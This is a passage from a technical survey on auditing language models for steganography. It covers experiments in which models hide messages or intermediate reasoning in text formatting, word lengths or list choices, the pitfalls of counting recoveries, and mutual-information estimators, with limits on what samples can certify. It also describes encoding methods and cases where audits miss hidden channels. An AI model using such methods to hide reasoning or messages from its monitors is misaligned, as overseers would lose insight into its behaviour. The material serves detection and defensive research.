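All these senders received the message they had to hide. A model hiding its own reasoning would have to work out each step while writing about something else, then use the hidden steps to reach its conclusion. Schulz and colleagues found that this was much harder for models to learn. They asked Qwen to track a value that switched between 0 and 1 over five steps, and to hide each intermediate value in the formatting of its answer to a mathematics question. After 760 training steps of reinforcement learning, it encoded 69% of the values correctly, where guessing gives 50%. When it was given the values,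 it learned to hide them almost perfectly in about a hundred training steps. With fine-tuning, hidden reasoning took 2.4 to 20 times as many training steps as hiding a given message, and some models never learned it.

They found one exception, a task that asks the model to list many arbitrary ways of packing a bag. Each attempt could carry one bit by including or leaving out the first item. GPT-5.5 needed only instructions and examples to encode 24 steps this way, and its final answer was right 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it had to answer without writing anything down. A rate measured with messages given to the model therefore can't be used as a rate of hidden reasoning, and either rate may depend heavily on the task.

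### How recovery counts mislead

A higher score doesn't always mean that a model's output contains hidden information. Zolkowski and colleagues reported that GPT-4.5 did slightly better at keeping track of a changing state when told to hide its reasoning in its answer, scoring 75.6% with one code against 72.1% without. Schulz and colleagues repeated the test on seven comparable models because GPT-4.5 was no longer available. They noticed that the instructions for hiding also explained the task more fully. Adding the same explanation to the ordinary prompt raised the scores of six models by 3.6 to 8.3 points. Two models still did better with one of the codes, by 3.7 and 5.3 points in a larger repeat, but their texts did not contain the hidden states, and decoding the texts gave results no better than chance.

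Tailor and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash hide short phrases in 7,200 texts, using six encoding rules. Each model then tried to decode its own texts. Together, the models correctly recovered 4,821 phrases, or 67%.

That percentage is hard to convert into bits because the messages were not random strings. The testers drew their phrases from a list of 412 different phrases, so recovering one demonstrates at most log₂ 412 ≈ 8.7 bits, even though a 20-character phrase normally takes 160 bits to store. A receiver can also use knowledge of English to repair a phrase it read imperfectly.

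To test whether receivers were really reading the text, the researchers took 58 texts that Gemini had decoded correctly, changed one letter of the hidden phrase in each, and checked by program that the new phrase was there. Gemini returned the old phrase 44 times and the new one four times. For example, it read "meeia molds us" as "media molds us". If the researchers had compared its guesses with the original phrases, they would have counted those 44 as successes.

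Other edits showed that Gemini was using the hidden phrase. When the researchers replaced the whole phrase, Gemini returned the new one in 48 of 49 cases. When they changed the surrounding text but kept the phrase, it returned the original phrase in 59 of 60. Gemini probably corrected many of the one-letter changes as if they were spelling mistakes, though the experiment can't confirm this. Nobody could correct an altered encryption key this way, so a rate measured with English phrases may not hold for random data.

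Receivers sometimes recover messages that were not hidden. In an extended study of six models, Llama 3.1 8B's receivers recovered 9.3% of messages, but nearly three-quarters of those appeared openly in the text. An auditor should find and exclude these before calculating the recovery rate for hidden messages.

A failed recovery is also ambiguous, because either the sender or the receiver may have failed. Tailor and colleagues separated the two cases with a verifier, a program that is given the message and checks whether any of a fixed set of extraction methods can rebuild it from the text. The verifier found 168 texts from which the message could be rebuilt although the receiver had missed it. Counting them as successes would raise the overall success rate from 67% to 69%.

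The verifier's count, in turn, depends on which encodings it checks for. One rule required the sender to convert the phrase to binary but didn't specify how the digits should appear in the answer. The first version of the verifier searched for literal zeros and ones and found none in Gemini's 400 texts under this rule, yet Gemini recovered 331 of the phrases. The researchers then found that many of the texts represented the digits by word lengths or first letters. Across all the rules, 706 texts used unspecified patterns of this kind, and 675 of those texts were from Gemini. Including them raised the share of Gemini's texts with a verified message from 42.8%, the lowest of the three models, to 71.0%, the highest.

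Because the researchers devised these extra methods after looking at the texts, they had to check that the methods didn't find messages that weren't there. They paired 1,500 texts with unrelated messages and ran the same search. It found no matches, so the rate of accidental matches is probably below 0.2%. The first version of the verifier had left about 3,900 texts unexplained, so at that rate at most about eight of the 706 would be accidental, provided the unrelated messages were typical.

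Even the expanded verifier did not account for 946 of the successful recoveries, about one in five. These texts may contain patterns that nobody has found, and in some of them the receiver may have inferred the phrase from partial clues. An auditor can use a verifier to confirm that a text contains a hidden message, but not to rule one out.

Results also depend strongly on which model does the decoding. Tailor and colleagues gave three models the same 158 texts, in which word lengths encoded the message. Gemini recovered 157 messages, GPT-5.4-mini recovered 19, and Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered only one. An auditor using only Claude would have concluded that the texts carried almost no hidden information.

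To find out where the weaker receivers went wrong, the researchers took 72 of Gemini's texts and split the decoding into two steps. When told which features to read and where, GPT-5.4-mini extracted the hidden symbols correctly from only 29 texts, but it rebuilt all 72 messages when given the correct symbols. Reading off word lengths is trivial for an ordinary program, so a test that relies on a language model to decode can greatly underestimate what a receiver with simple software would recover.

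If recovery falls after paraphrasing, the paraphrase may have removed the message or only made it harder for the receiver to read. Either could explain the low recovery rates after paraphrasing in the 2023 experiments. Tailor and colleagues recommend checking for the encoded message, as well as counting recoveries, before and after any such defence.

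## Estimating mutual information from counts when messages are short

Both planted-message formulas score a receiver by how much of each message comes through correctly. They would give a low score to a receiver who always reads payload 3 as 7 and payload 7 as 3, although anyone who noticed the swap could undo it. When the payload has only a few possible values, an auditor can avoid this problem by counting how often each payload leads to each decoded symbol and estimating the mutual information from those counts.

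Security researchers have measured leaks from ordinary programs this way for well over a decade. *Statistical Measurement of Information Leakage* (Chatzikokolakis, Chothia and Guha, 2010) treats a program's secret as the input of a noisy channel and what an attacker can observe as the output. The researchers ran the program many times, filled in the table of counts, and calculated how large an estimate chance alone could produce.

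### Why chance looks like information

Let nᵢⱼ be the number of trials in which the sender hid payload i and the receiver read symbol j. Let aᵢ and bⱼ be the totals for row i and column j, and N the number of trials. The plug-in estimate uses the observed shares as if they were the true probabilities:

Î = Σᵢⱼ (nᵢⱼ/N) log₂ [N nᵢⱼ / (aᵢ bⱼ)].

Suppose a sender hides a 0 four times and a 1 four times, and the receiver gets three of each right. The estimated mutual information is 0.19 bits per trial. But a receiver who guessed by tossing a coin would get at least six of eight right about one time in seven, even though the true mutual information would be zero. Averaging over repeated tests doesn't fix this, because the estimate can never be negative. It is zero only if every row of the table of counts has exactly the same proportions, and chance differences between rows push it above zero.

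Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, derives the average excess in a few lines. A sample usually looks more uneven than its source, so the plug-in entropy of a variable with k possible values is too low, by about (k − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits on average. Mutual information equals H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y). With r payloads and c symbols, the joint entropy has rc possible values and the largest error, and it enters with a minus sign. The errors combine to

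(rc − 1) − (r − 1) − (c − 1) = (r − 1)(c − 1),

so the plug-in estimate is too high by about

(r − 1)(c − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits.

The Miller–Madow correction subtracts this amount. For a four-bit payload and a receiver who returns one of 16 symbols, the bias is 225/1,386 ≈ 0.16 bits with 1,000 trials. Without the correction, an auditor would estimate that a channel carrying no information carries 0.16 bits per message. With 10,000 trials, the bias falls to 0.016 bits.

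The formula gives only the largest term of the bias. If all payloads and symbols are equally likely, 1,000 trials average about four per cell, and the exact mean of the uncorrected estimate is about 0.17 bits for a channel that carries no information. The corrected estimate is therefore still about 0.01 bits too high on average.

Bâ's example is a table of drivers' ages and the severity of their insurance claims, with a true mutual information of 0.014 bits. With 100 drivers, the plug-in estimate is too high by 0.043 bits, three times the true value. Bâ recommends the correction for up to 200 samples and considers it optional from 500. That advice suits a table of 12 cells, but the plug-in estimate for a 16 by 16 table with 500 trials still has a bias of about 0.3 bits.

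### Tables with many empty cells

The Miller–Madow correction works only if most of the cells that can be occupied contain several trials. Suppose the receiver returns free text, and 1,000 trials with 16 payloads produce 1,000 different texts. Each text appears with only one payload, so the plug-in estimate is almost 4 bits, the full entropy of the payload, even if the channel carries no information. The correction subtracts 10.8 bits, leaving about −6.8 bits.

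*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) reports this problem in small neural networks that divide their inputs into regions, where it estimates how much the region reveals about an input's class. When there were fewer than 5 occupied regions per 100 samples, the correction subtracted 0.11 bits from an average estimate of 1.44. When there were more than 30 per 100, it subtracted 3.7 bits from an estimate of 2.6. The spread between training runs fell from 0.15 bits in the first case to 0.03 in the second, so an auditor who judged the estimates by their consistency would have preferred the least accurate ones.

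Other corrections rest on different assumptions. Shrinkage estimators mix the observed shares with a simple target, often equal shares for every cell, assuming the truth is close to it. An even table has zero mutual information, so heavy shrinkage toward it can hide a real leak. Bayesian estimators start from a prior over possible tables, and with few trials per cell the prior largely determines the answer. One of them, NSB, relies on coincidences, meaning trials that land in the same cell. The ReLU study left NSB out of its comparison because coincidences disappear when almost every region holds a single sample.

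Coverage-based estimators, such as Chao–Shen, use the cells seen exactly once to correct for cells not yet seen, like the ecological correction for a model's unseen meanings. In the ReLU study, they failed less visibly than Miller–Madow. With more than 90 occupied regions per 100 samples, their results looked reasonable but stayed within 0.07 bits of the maximum possible value. They correct the three entropies separately, and when nearly every symbol is new, H(Y) and H(X,Y) get almost the same correction, which cancels in the subtraction.

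A better remedy is to merge the symbols into fewer groups. Merging cannot raise the true mutual information, so the true value for the smaller table is a lower bound on the true value for the original table. The auditor has to choose the groups without looking at which payloads the symbols go with, or the choice will add spurious information. When trials are easy to run, the auditor can run more of them instead. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) mostly reported plug-in estimates because its samples far outnumbered the possible values.

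Some later security tools depend less on filling the table of counts. *HyLeak*, by Biondi, Kawamoto and colleagues, combines exact analysis of a program's source code with sampling. In *Hybrid Statistical Estimation of Mutual Information and its Application to Information Flow* (2018), sampling alone always had much larger errors than this combination on a random-walk program. But an auditor cannot determine a language model's behaviour from its source code. F-BLEAU, described in docs.rs' *fbleau 0.2.0*, treats the system as a black box and estimates leakage from the error rate of a classifier that guesses the secret.

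### The accuracy shortcut

Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, points out that for a one-bit payload, calculating 1 − h(a) instead of using the table gives a small positive number on average for a channel that carries nothing. Here a is the share of bits the receiver gets right, and h is the entropy of a yes-or-no event. The planted-message formula reduces to the same expression when n = 1.

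The size of the error follows from the shape of the curve. Near a = ½, 1 − h(a) is approximately (2/ln 2)(a − ½)². For a receiver who guesses at random, (a − ½)² averages 1/(4N), so the shortcut averages

1 / (2N ln 2) bits,

or 0.0007 bits at 1,000 trials. This is also the bias of a two by two table, and the same subtraction corrects it.

The table is more accurate than the shortcut when a defence leaves the receiver with nothing to read and the receiver always returns the same symbol. If 520 of 1,000 payload bits happen to be 0, a receiver who always answers 0 is right 52% of the time, so the shortcut gives 0.001 bits. The table gives exactly zero because it has only one column.

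The shortcut can also be far too low. If the receiver reads every 0 correctly but only half of the 1s, the accuracy is 75% and the shortcut gives 0.19 bits. The mutual information is 0.31 bits, because a receiver who reads a 1 can be certain of it.

Corrected estimates are sometimes negative. Metere replaces negative estimates with zero, as do Chatzikokolakis and colleagues. This is harmless for a single result. But averaged over many tests of one-bit channels that carry no information but whose output varies, it brings back about half of the bias that the correction removed, so an auditor who intends to average results should keep the negative values.

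### Telling a leak from noise

Even a well-corrected estimate will often be positive for a channel that carries no information, so the auditor also needs to know how large the estimate could be by chance. The simplest way to find out is to pair the payloads with the decoded symbols at random and recalculate the estimate. Shuffling breaks any connection between the two lists but leaves the number of trials and the frequency of each symbol unchanged. Tailor and colleagues used mismatched texts and messages for a similar purpose when testing their verifier.

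*Time Protection* (2018), a study of leaks between programs that share a processor, shuffled each dataset 100 times and used the results to set a 95% limit for a channel with no leak. *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* (2022) used 1,000 repetitions. Whether an estimate exceeds its limit matters more than its size. In the 2018 study, one channel on an Arm chip had an estimate of 0.062 bits, below its limit of 0.074, so there was no evidence of a leak. A channel on an Intel chip had a smaller estimate, 0.051 bits, but its limit was only 0.004, so it was almost certainly leaking. An estimate below the limit doesn't prove that a channel is closed, because a larger sample might reveal a small leak.

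A chi-square test is faster than shuffling. If a channel carries no information and the sample is large, 2N ln 2 times the plug-in estimate follows a chi-square distribution with (r − 1)(c − 1) degrees of freedom, where N is the number of trials and the table has r rows and c columns. For the 16 by 16 table with 1,000 trials, the 95% limit is 0.19 bits. But the approximation is poor at four trials per cell, and roughly one in five channels that carry no information would exceed that limit instead of one in 20, an error that shuffling avoids.

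Both tests assume independent trials. The auditor should draw a new random payload for each trial and randomise the order, so that a change in the model or server halfway through affects all payloads alike. If one answer carries several symbols, the auditor should shuffle whole answers, because symbols in the same answer may share errors.

When the estimate exceeds the limit, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the corrected estimate. For a one-bit channel that gets 11% of bits wrong, 1,000 trials give about 0.50 ± 0.06 bits. When the estimate is within the limit, the interval runs from zero to 1.65 standard errors above the corrected estimate. An auditor who finds no leak should also report the upper end of this interval, because the test may have ruled out all but a small leak or may have been too small to detect much.

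### How many trials, and how many features

An auditor should fix the number of trials beforehand, because checking after every batch and stopping at the first significant result produces too many false alarms. Chothia, Kawamoto and Novakovic present leakiEst, a program that carries out these calculations, in *A Tool for Estimating Information Leakage*. They warn that a table with hundreds of cells may need tens of thousands of samples.

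*LeakWatch* (Chothia, Kawamoto and Novakovic, 2014) chooses the number of trials automatically, running a Java program repeatedly until there are at least four trials per cell and the corrected estimate has stopped changing. In one test, four simulated diners used a protocol that should reveal whether one of them had paid the bill, but not who. After 2,600 runs, the tool estimated that an eavesdropper learned 1.15 of the 2 bits needed to identify the payer. The messages themselves revealed nothing, but the payer was usually among the last to announce a result because they had stopped to send payment details. When every diner waited a tenth of a second before announcing, the tool found no evidence of a leak after 5,700 runs.

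That stopping rule makes the estimate stable, but it does not guarantee that the test can detect a leak of a particular size. For a 16 by 16 table, the chi-square approximation implies that about 4,200 trials give an 80% chance of detecting 0.01 bits per message. Detecting a leak half that size takes roughly twice as many trials. Seyfried, Sen and Tomamichel (2025) prove in *Testing (Conditional) Mutual Information* that, apart from constant and logarithmic factors, even the best test needs d/ε trials to distinguish zero from a small leak ε in a table with d payloads and d symbols. Doubling d therefore roughly doubles the trials needed, although it quadruples the number of cells.

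Auditors rarely know in advance which feature of a text holds the payload, and testing more features produces more false alarms. If 50 independent features carry no information and each is tested against a 95% limit, there is a 92% chance that at least one exceeds its limit. The LeakWatch study ran 48 such tests on a cipher to find which bits of its internal state affect the output. The cipher uses only 20 of those bits, so one or two of the other 28 could be expected to exceed the limit by chance.

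The simplest safeguard is to divide the permitted error rate by the number of features. With 50 features and an overall rate of 5%, each feature must be tested at the 0.1% level, which requires at least 999 shuffles. This is stricter than necessary if the features overlap, as word length and sentence length do. The auditor can instead shuffle the payloads, test every feature against the same shuffle, and record the strongest result. Repeating this many times shows how strong the best result tends to be when none of the 50 features carries information about the payload.

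Features also need a common scale if they are to be ranked. Chothia and colleagues visited 500 websites ten times each through Tor, a network that hides its users' traffic, and used leakiEst to rank traffic features by how much they reveal about which site a user is visiting. Spikes in the traffic were the most revealing, while average packet size, which earlier researchers had suggested, contained no useful information. By the bias formula, a useless feature with two values would have a plug-in estimate of 0.07 bits in that dataset, and one with ten values about 0.65. Raw estimates would therefore favour features with many values. The top-ranked feature's estimate is also probably too high by chance, so the auditor should measure that feature again on new trials before reporting a rate.

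### Finding the best mix of messages

Test messages are usually uniform, with every payload equally likely. This is enough to detect a leak. If uniform messages convey nothing, every payload produces the same distribution of symbols, so using some payloads more often than others would convey nothing either. But testing with uniform messages can underestimate how much a channel carries. When the copy editor changes "rapid" and "swift" to "fast", four equally common synonyms convey 0.81 bits per word, while the capacity is 1 bit.

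The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds the best frequencies from the table. Let W(y|x) be the share of trials with payload x in which the receiver reads y, let Q(x) be the current frequency of x, and let p(y) be the resulting frequency of y. The algorithm calculates for each payload

D(x) = Σ_y W(y|x) log₂ [W(y|x) / p(y)],

which measures how far the symbols that follow x differ from the symbols overall. It then multiplies each Q(x) by 2^D(x), rescales the results to add up to one, and repeats. Payloads that stand out become more common, and those that resemble the rest become rarer.

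In the copy editor example, each synonym starts with a frequency of ¼, so the reader sees "quick" a quarter of the time and "fast" the rest. D is 2 bits for "quick" and log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.415 bits for each of the others. Multiplying each frequency by 2^D gives 1 for "quick" and ⅓ for each of the others. Dividing by their sum, 2, gives new frequencies of ½ and ⅙. The reader now sees the two words equally often, so D is 1 bit for every synonym.

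The average of D(x), weighted by Q(x), is the mutual information at the current frequencies. The largest D(x) is an upper limit on the capacity. When the two are equal, as they are here after one step, the algorithm has found the capacity. Noisy channels usually take more steps, and until then the gap between the two figures is the most by which the current mutual information can fall short of the capacity.

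The algorithm treats the table as exact, so it also maximises over the noise. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues tested a remailer, a server that reorders encrypted messages so that an observer can't match senders with recipients. They sent in three messages at a time, in each of the six possible orders, and recorded the order in which the messages left. After 1,000 runs, the algorithm estimated the capacity at 0.023 bits. The counts, which can be reconstructed from the published percentages, give a plug-in estimate of 0.012 bits at the frequencies with which the researchers used the six input orders, so nearly half of the published figure comes from the maximisation.

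The researchers concluded that there was no evidence of a leak, because they put the 95% limit for a channel that carries no information at 0.0355 bits. Their chi-square formula gives 0.027 bits for a table of this size, which leads to the same conclusion by a smaller margin, but the formula does not allow for the maximisation over frequencies. An auditor can avoid this problem by using half of the trials to find the best frequencies and the other half to estimate the mutual information at those frequencies.

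The result is the capacity of one table, assuming the sender keeps the same encoding and changes only how often each payload occurs. A sender who must avoid detection might not be able to use the frequencies that achieve this capacity.

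## Neural estimators and the limit on what samples can certify

A table of counts doesn't work when the payload could be anywhere in a page of text or an image, and an auditor who counts only a few features has to guess which ones the sender uses. Estimators for high-dimensional data try to avoid that guess. They take N pairs of a payload M and the complete output Y that carried it, and look for any difference between these pairs and pairs with the payloads shuffled.

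Mutual information measures exactly this difference, because it equals the divergence between the two kinds of pair:

I(M;Y) = average of ln [p(m,y) / (p(m) p(y))] over true pairs.

The ratio shows how many times more often a payload and an output occur together than if they were unrelated. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is 1.44 bits. *MIST* (Gritsai, Richards and colleagues, 2025) divides existing estimators into those that approximate the probabilities and those that approximate only the ratio.

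### Counting near neighbours

The method known as KSG, which Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger published in 2004, works with distances. The auditor first has to turn each payload and output into a list of numbers, for example with a sentence encoder. The distance between two pairs is the larger of the distance between their payloads and the distance between their outputs. For each pair i, the method finds the distance to its k-th nearest pair. It then counts how many other payloads lie within that distance, aᵢ, and how many other outputs do, bᵢ. The estimate is

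Î = ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(aᵢ + 1) + ψ(bᵢ + 1)],

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. If payload and output are closely related, the pairs with similar payloads are also the pairs with similar outputs. Both counts are then small, and the estimate is high.

Neither count can fall below k − 1, because the k − 1 closer pairs are near in both payload and output. The estimate therefore cannot exceed ψ(N) − ψ(k), which is 5.98 nats, or 8.6 bits, for 1,000 pairs and k = 3. KSG also tends to underestimate when the relation is very tight, because it assumes that the samples are spread evenly within each neighbourhood. With many dimensions, even the nearest neighbours are far away. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) write in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* that traditional methods often break down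 beyond about ten dimensions in total, since the number of samples they need grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

### Telling true pairs from shuffled ones

MINE, the method introduced in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation* (2018), trains a neural network, the critic, to give each pair a score T(m,y). A result by Donsker and Varadhan guarantees that, for any critic,

I(M;Y) ≥ average of T over true pairs − ln (average of e^T over shuffled pairs).

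The two sides are equal when T is the logarithm of the ratio above, so training adjusts the critic to make the right-hand side as large as possible. If the averages were exact, the result would never be too high, and any shortfall would come entirely from an imperfect critic.

Averaging over a finite sample can make the estimate far too high, because the average of e^T depends mostly on rare shuffled pairs with very high scores. Suppose a sender hides a 20-bit payload that anyone can read, and a critic (scoring in bits) gives 40 to any text that contains the payload it is paired with and 0 to any other. True pairs average 40. A shuffled pair matches by chance about once in a million, so a sample of 1,000 almost certainly contains no match. The second term is then zero and the estimate is 40 bits, twice the length of the payload. The exact average would include the rare matches, which make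 the second term 20 bits and the estimate the correct 20.

A variant called SMILE limits the scores before exponentiating them. This makes the estimate steadier, but it is no longer a guaranteed lower bound. When Abdelaleem and colleagues tested SMILE on data with a true value of 8 bits, it greatly overestimated that value as the sample grew.

According to a theorem in the MINE paper, the number of samples needed for an accurate result grows only polynomially. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, found a misapplied inequality in the proof and showed that the bound depends exponentially on the size of the scores. *Modular Neural Wiretap Codes for Fading Channels* (2024) uses MINE to estimate how much an eavesdropper learns about a secret message, but limits the signal to 16 dimensions because MINE often has high bias and variance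 beyond that.

InfoNCE replaces the troublesome average with a line-up. The critic sees one payload and K texts, only one of which carries it, and has to pick out the right text:

Î = average over i of ln [ e^T(mᵢ,yᵢ) / ( (1/K) Σⱼ e^T(mᵢ,yⱼ) ) ].

The numerator also appears in the sum, so the fraction is at most K and the estimate at most ln K. A line-up, or batch, of 128 texts can show at most 7 bits, and a 20-bit payload would need a batch of over a million. InfoNCE estimates vary little and err on the low side. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) omits the factor 1/K from the formula, so an auditor who copied it would never get a result above zero.

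### Subtracting two entropies

An auditor can also train two language models on the outputs, one that sees the payload and one that doesn't, and compare how well they predict the text:

Î = average of −ln q(y) − average of −ln q(y|m).

Here q(y) is the probability that the plain model gives the text, and q(y|m) is the probability from the model that sees the payload. Each average is an upper bound on an entropy, but the difference between two upper bounds is neither an upper nor a lower bound. The estimate is too high if the plain model is further from the truth, and too low if the model that sees the payload is further from it. With a hidden message, the estimate is more likely to be too low because the model that sees the payload has to learn the code.

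McAllester and Stratos tried this difference-of-entropies method on text. They estimated that two news articles on related events share about 120 bits, and that an English sentence and its German translation share about 55. Randomly matched articles gave −2.4 bits and randomly matched sentences −2.6, although the true value is presumably zero in both cases. An error of that size is small compared with 120 bits, but it would hide a payload of two bits per answer.

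### Removing noise with and without the payload

Diffusion models generate images by learning to remove random noise. If knowing the payload helps a model restore a noisy image, the image contains information about the payload. Yu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *MMG*, use an exact form of this relation:

I(M;Y) = ½ ∫ [E(γ) − E(γ|M)] dγ.

E(γ) is the smallest possible average squared error when the signal-to-noise ratio is γ, and E(γ|M) is the smallest error for a denoiser that also knows the payload. The integral covers all noise levels. A trained network never quite reaches the smallest error, and the two errors enter the integral with opposite signs, so the estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge.

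When the true value is high, diffusion estimators usually underestimate it. The best denoiser would have to respond to very fine detail, but networks tend to learn smooth functions. Training also starts from data with a little noise already added, and Foresti and colleagues show that this can remove much of the information when the variables are tightly related. A payload hidden in tiny changes of pixel brightness could be lost this way. On small samples, they found that diffusion estimators tend to overestimate instead.

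Text consists of discrete tokens, so noise can't be added to it as it can to pixel brightness. Foresti, Franzese and Michiardi (2026) introduced INFO-SEDD for such data in *Information Estimation with Discrete Diffusion*. It blanks out tokens at random, trains a network to restore them, and estimates mutual information by comparing the network's predictions when the payload is visible and when it is blanked out. They tested it on news summaries, pairing each summary with its own article with probability ρ and with a random article otherwise. The true mutual information is unknown, but it should rise almost linearly with ρ. INFO-SEDD's estimates followed that line more closely than any competitor's, while MINDE, a diffusion estimator for continuous data, gave no meaningful result.

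### How much a sample can prove

An auditor who wants to show that a model is sending hidden messages needs more than a good guess. The auditor needs a lower bound that is almost certainly right, whatever code the sender uses. McAllester and Stratos proved that such a bound can never be large. Take any procedure that computes a number from N pairs and, for every possible distribution, has at least a 99% chance of giving a number no higher than the true mutual information. Then, for any distribution and any N of at least 50, there is at least a 96% chance that the number is no higher than

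2 ln N + 5 nats.

For a million pairs, this is 32.6 nats, or 47 bits per answer, which is less than a 56-bit key for DES, an encryption standard from the 1970s. Each doubling of the sample adds only 2 bits, so certifying a 128-bit payload would take about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ pairs. A better network can't raise the limit, because it doesn't depend on the estimator.

An auditor can learn little from a sample about events too rare to appear in it. To prove that payload-bearing texts stand out, the auditor has to show that texts like them almost never occur among ordinary texts. If one in N ordinary texts were like them, a sample of N ordinary texts would still have at least a one in four chance of containing none. But the payload-bearing texts would then stand out by at most ln N nats, so the auditor can't safely certify more than that.

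The factor of 2 in the theorem comes from repeated outcomes. Mutual information cannot exceed the payload's entropy, so certifying 100 bits of mutual information also certifies at least 100 bits of entropy. Suppose the payloads have 1,000 bits of entropy, and N = 1 million samples contain no repeats. Compare a smaller source that keeps the 34N² most likely payloads and spreads the remaining probability evenly over another 34N². The samples form about N²/2 pairs, and each pair coincides on one of these spread-out payloads with probability at most 1/(34N²), so the chance of any such repeat is at most about 1.5%. Without one, the samples look just like those from the larger source. But the smaller source has only 68N² payloads, so its entropy is at most 46 bits. A procedure that has to be right about the smaller source therefore cannot report more than 46 bits for either.

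The earlier sender who could choose only a 32-bit seed is a practical example of such a source. A thousand of that sender's answers to one prompt would probably all differ and would give no evidence of the limit.

In *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019), Ozair, Lynch and colleagues conclude from a version of the theorem that the required sample size grows exponentially with the mutual information. They propose a different measure of dependence, which they argue generalises better from samples. This measure is not in bits, so it can't give the rate of a hidden channel.

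An estimate far above the certifiable limit may still happen to be right. The table compares results from two tests, in nats. McAllester and Stratos used pairs of 128-number lists with a known correlation and trained each estimator on 384,000 pairs. The INFO-SEDD test used pairs of 50-symbol sequences and trained on 100,000 pairs.

| | Lists of 128 numbers | Sequences of 50 symbols |
|---|---|---|
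| True value | 106.3 | 50 |
| Most that the sample can certify | 30.7 | 28.0 |
| MINE | 34.6 | 7.2 |
| InfoNCE | 4.85 | – |
| Difference of entropies | 104.2 | – |
| MINDE | – | 32.6 |
| INFO-SEDD | – | 47.8 |

The two best estimates are nearly correct, but nobody could have known that from the samples alone. In the test with lists of numbers, the researchers also chose each estimator's settings to get as close as possible to the true value, which an auditor doesn't know. In the test with symbols, the information averages 1 nat per position, so a network may be able to learn the relation piece by piece. It couldn't do that with a code that spreads each payload bit over the whole text.

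### Ceilings and known probabilities

The theorem limits proof that a lot of information is passing. It does not limit ceilings such as the average surprisal under a reference model, because an ordinary sample is enough to measure an average. If no surprisal can exceed F, McAllester and Stratos note, the measured average has a probability of at least 1 − δ of being within

F √(ln(2/δ) / 2N)

of its true value. Suppose the reference model gives every token a probability of at least one in ten million. A 500-token answer then has a surprisal of at most 11,600 bits. With a million answers, the margin at 99% confidence is 19 bits. An average of 783 bits, the figure for Llama 2's answers in 2023, would thus give a certified ceiling of 802 bits per answer, while the same sample could never certify that more than 47 bits were being sent.

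An auditor who plants the messages can also certify far more than 47 bits, because the theorem applies only to procedures that know nothing about the distribution. If the auditor drew each message at random from 2ⁿ equally likely strings, its entropy is exactly n bits, and there is no need to infer it from repeats. A decoder then reads each text and gives every possible message a probability q(m|y). The mutual information is at least

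n − average of −log₂ q(m|y).

For instance, if messages are 128 bits long and the decoder assigns 99% probability to its best guess and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over all strings, the surprisal is at most 134.6 bits. If the decoder recovers every message in 1,000 new trials, the average surprisal is 0.01 bits and the margin at 99% confidence is 6.9 bits, which certifies 121 bits per answer. An auditor who didn't know how the messages were drawn could certify at most 27 bits from the same trials. The auditor has to fix the decoder before the trials begin, because otherwise the decoder may have memorised the messages.

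The auditor may not need a decoder if the sender is the model itself and the auditor can read its token probabilities. The model receives a message m in its prompt and writes a text y. The auditor reruns the model over y with each possible message m′ in the prompt, and sums the token log-probabilities to get log p(y|m′). If the messages are equally likely, p(y) is the average of p(y|m′) over all messages, and the text contributes log₂ [p(y|m)/p(y)] bits. The mean of this value over many trials is an unbiased estimate of the mutual information.

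Suppose there are four messages. A text has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰ under the message the model received, and 2⁻¹⁰³, 2⁻¹⁰³ and 2⁻¹⁰⁴ under the others. The average over all four is 0.328 × 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the text contributes log₂(1/0.328) = 1.61 of the possible 2 bits.

A 16-bit message would require 65,536 runs for every text, and a 128-bit message would require 2^128, which is infeasible. Averaging over a random selection of messages doesn't solve the problem. McAllester and Stratos prove that someone with only N samples from the separate distributions of payloads and texts cannot certify more than ln N nats, even if they know the joint distribution exactly.

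For long messages, the auditor can instead get an upper bound by replacing p(y) with q(y), the probability the model gives the text with no message in the prompt. The average of log₂ [p(y|m)/q(y)] equals, in expectation, the mutual information plus the divergence between message-bearing and ordinary texts, so its expected value is never below the mutual information. The calculation takes only two model runs per text. If the sender reproduces the ordinary distribution exactly, the divergence is zero and the bound is exact. In the earlier example with four equally likely tokens, the payload raises the probability of two tokens from ¼ to ½, and the calculation correctly gives log₂ 2 = 1 bit per token.

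None of this works if altered sampling software, rather than the model, hides the message. The model's probabilities are then the same for every message, so the auditor would calculate zero hidden information.

### How accurate the estimators are

In July 2026, Foresti and colleagues compared the main families of estimators on data with known mutual information and concluded that none is best in every case. They made pairs of images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs) so that the two images in each pair were related only by label or by brightness. They represented each photograph as a list of 16 or 512 numbers from an image-recognition network. The table gives the size of the error in nats. "Slow" means that the method exceeded the time limit, and "unstable" means that it failed numerically.

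| Data | True value | KSG | InfoNCE | MINE | MINDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, same label | 2.3 | slow | slow | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Digits, related brightness | 5 | slow | slow | 2.30 | 0.93 |
| Photographs as 16 numbers | 2.3 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Photographs as 512 numbers | 2.3 | slow | 0.03 | 0.02 | unstable |

Neural estimators that compare true and shuffled pairs failed completely on the raw photographs but did much better when the photographs were summarised first. However, a network trained to recognise objects learns to ignore small changes in pixels, so its summary may discard a payload hidden in those changes. As with merged symbols in a table of counts, the true value for the summary is only a lower bound on that for the image.

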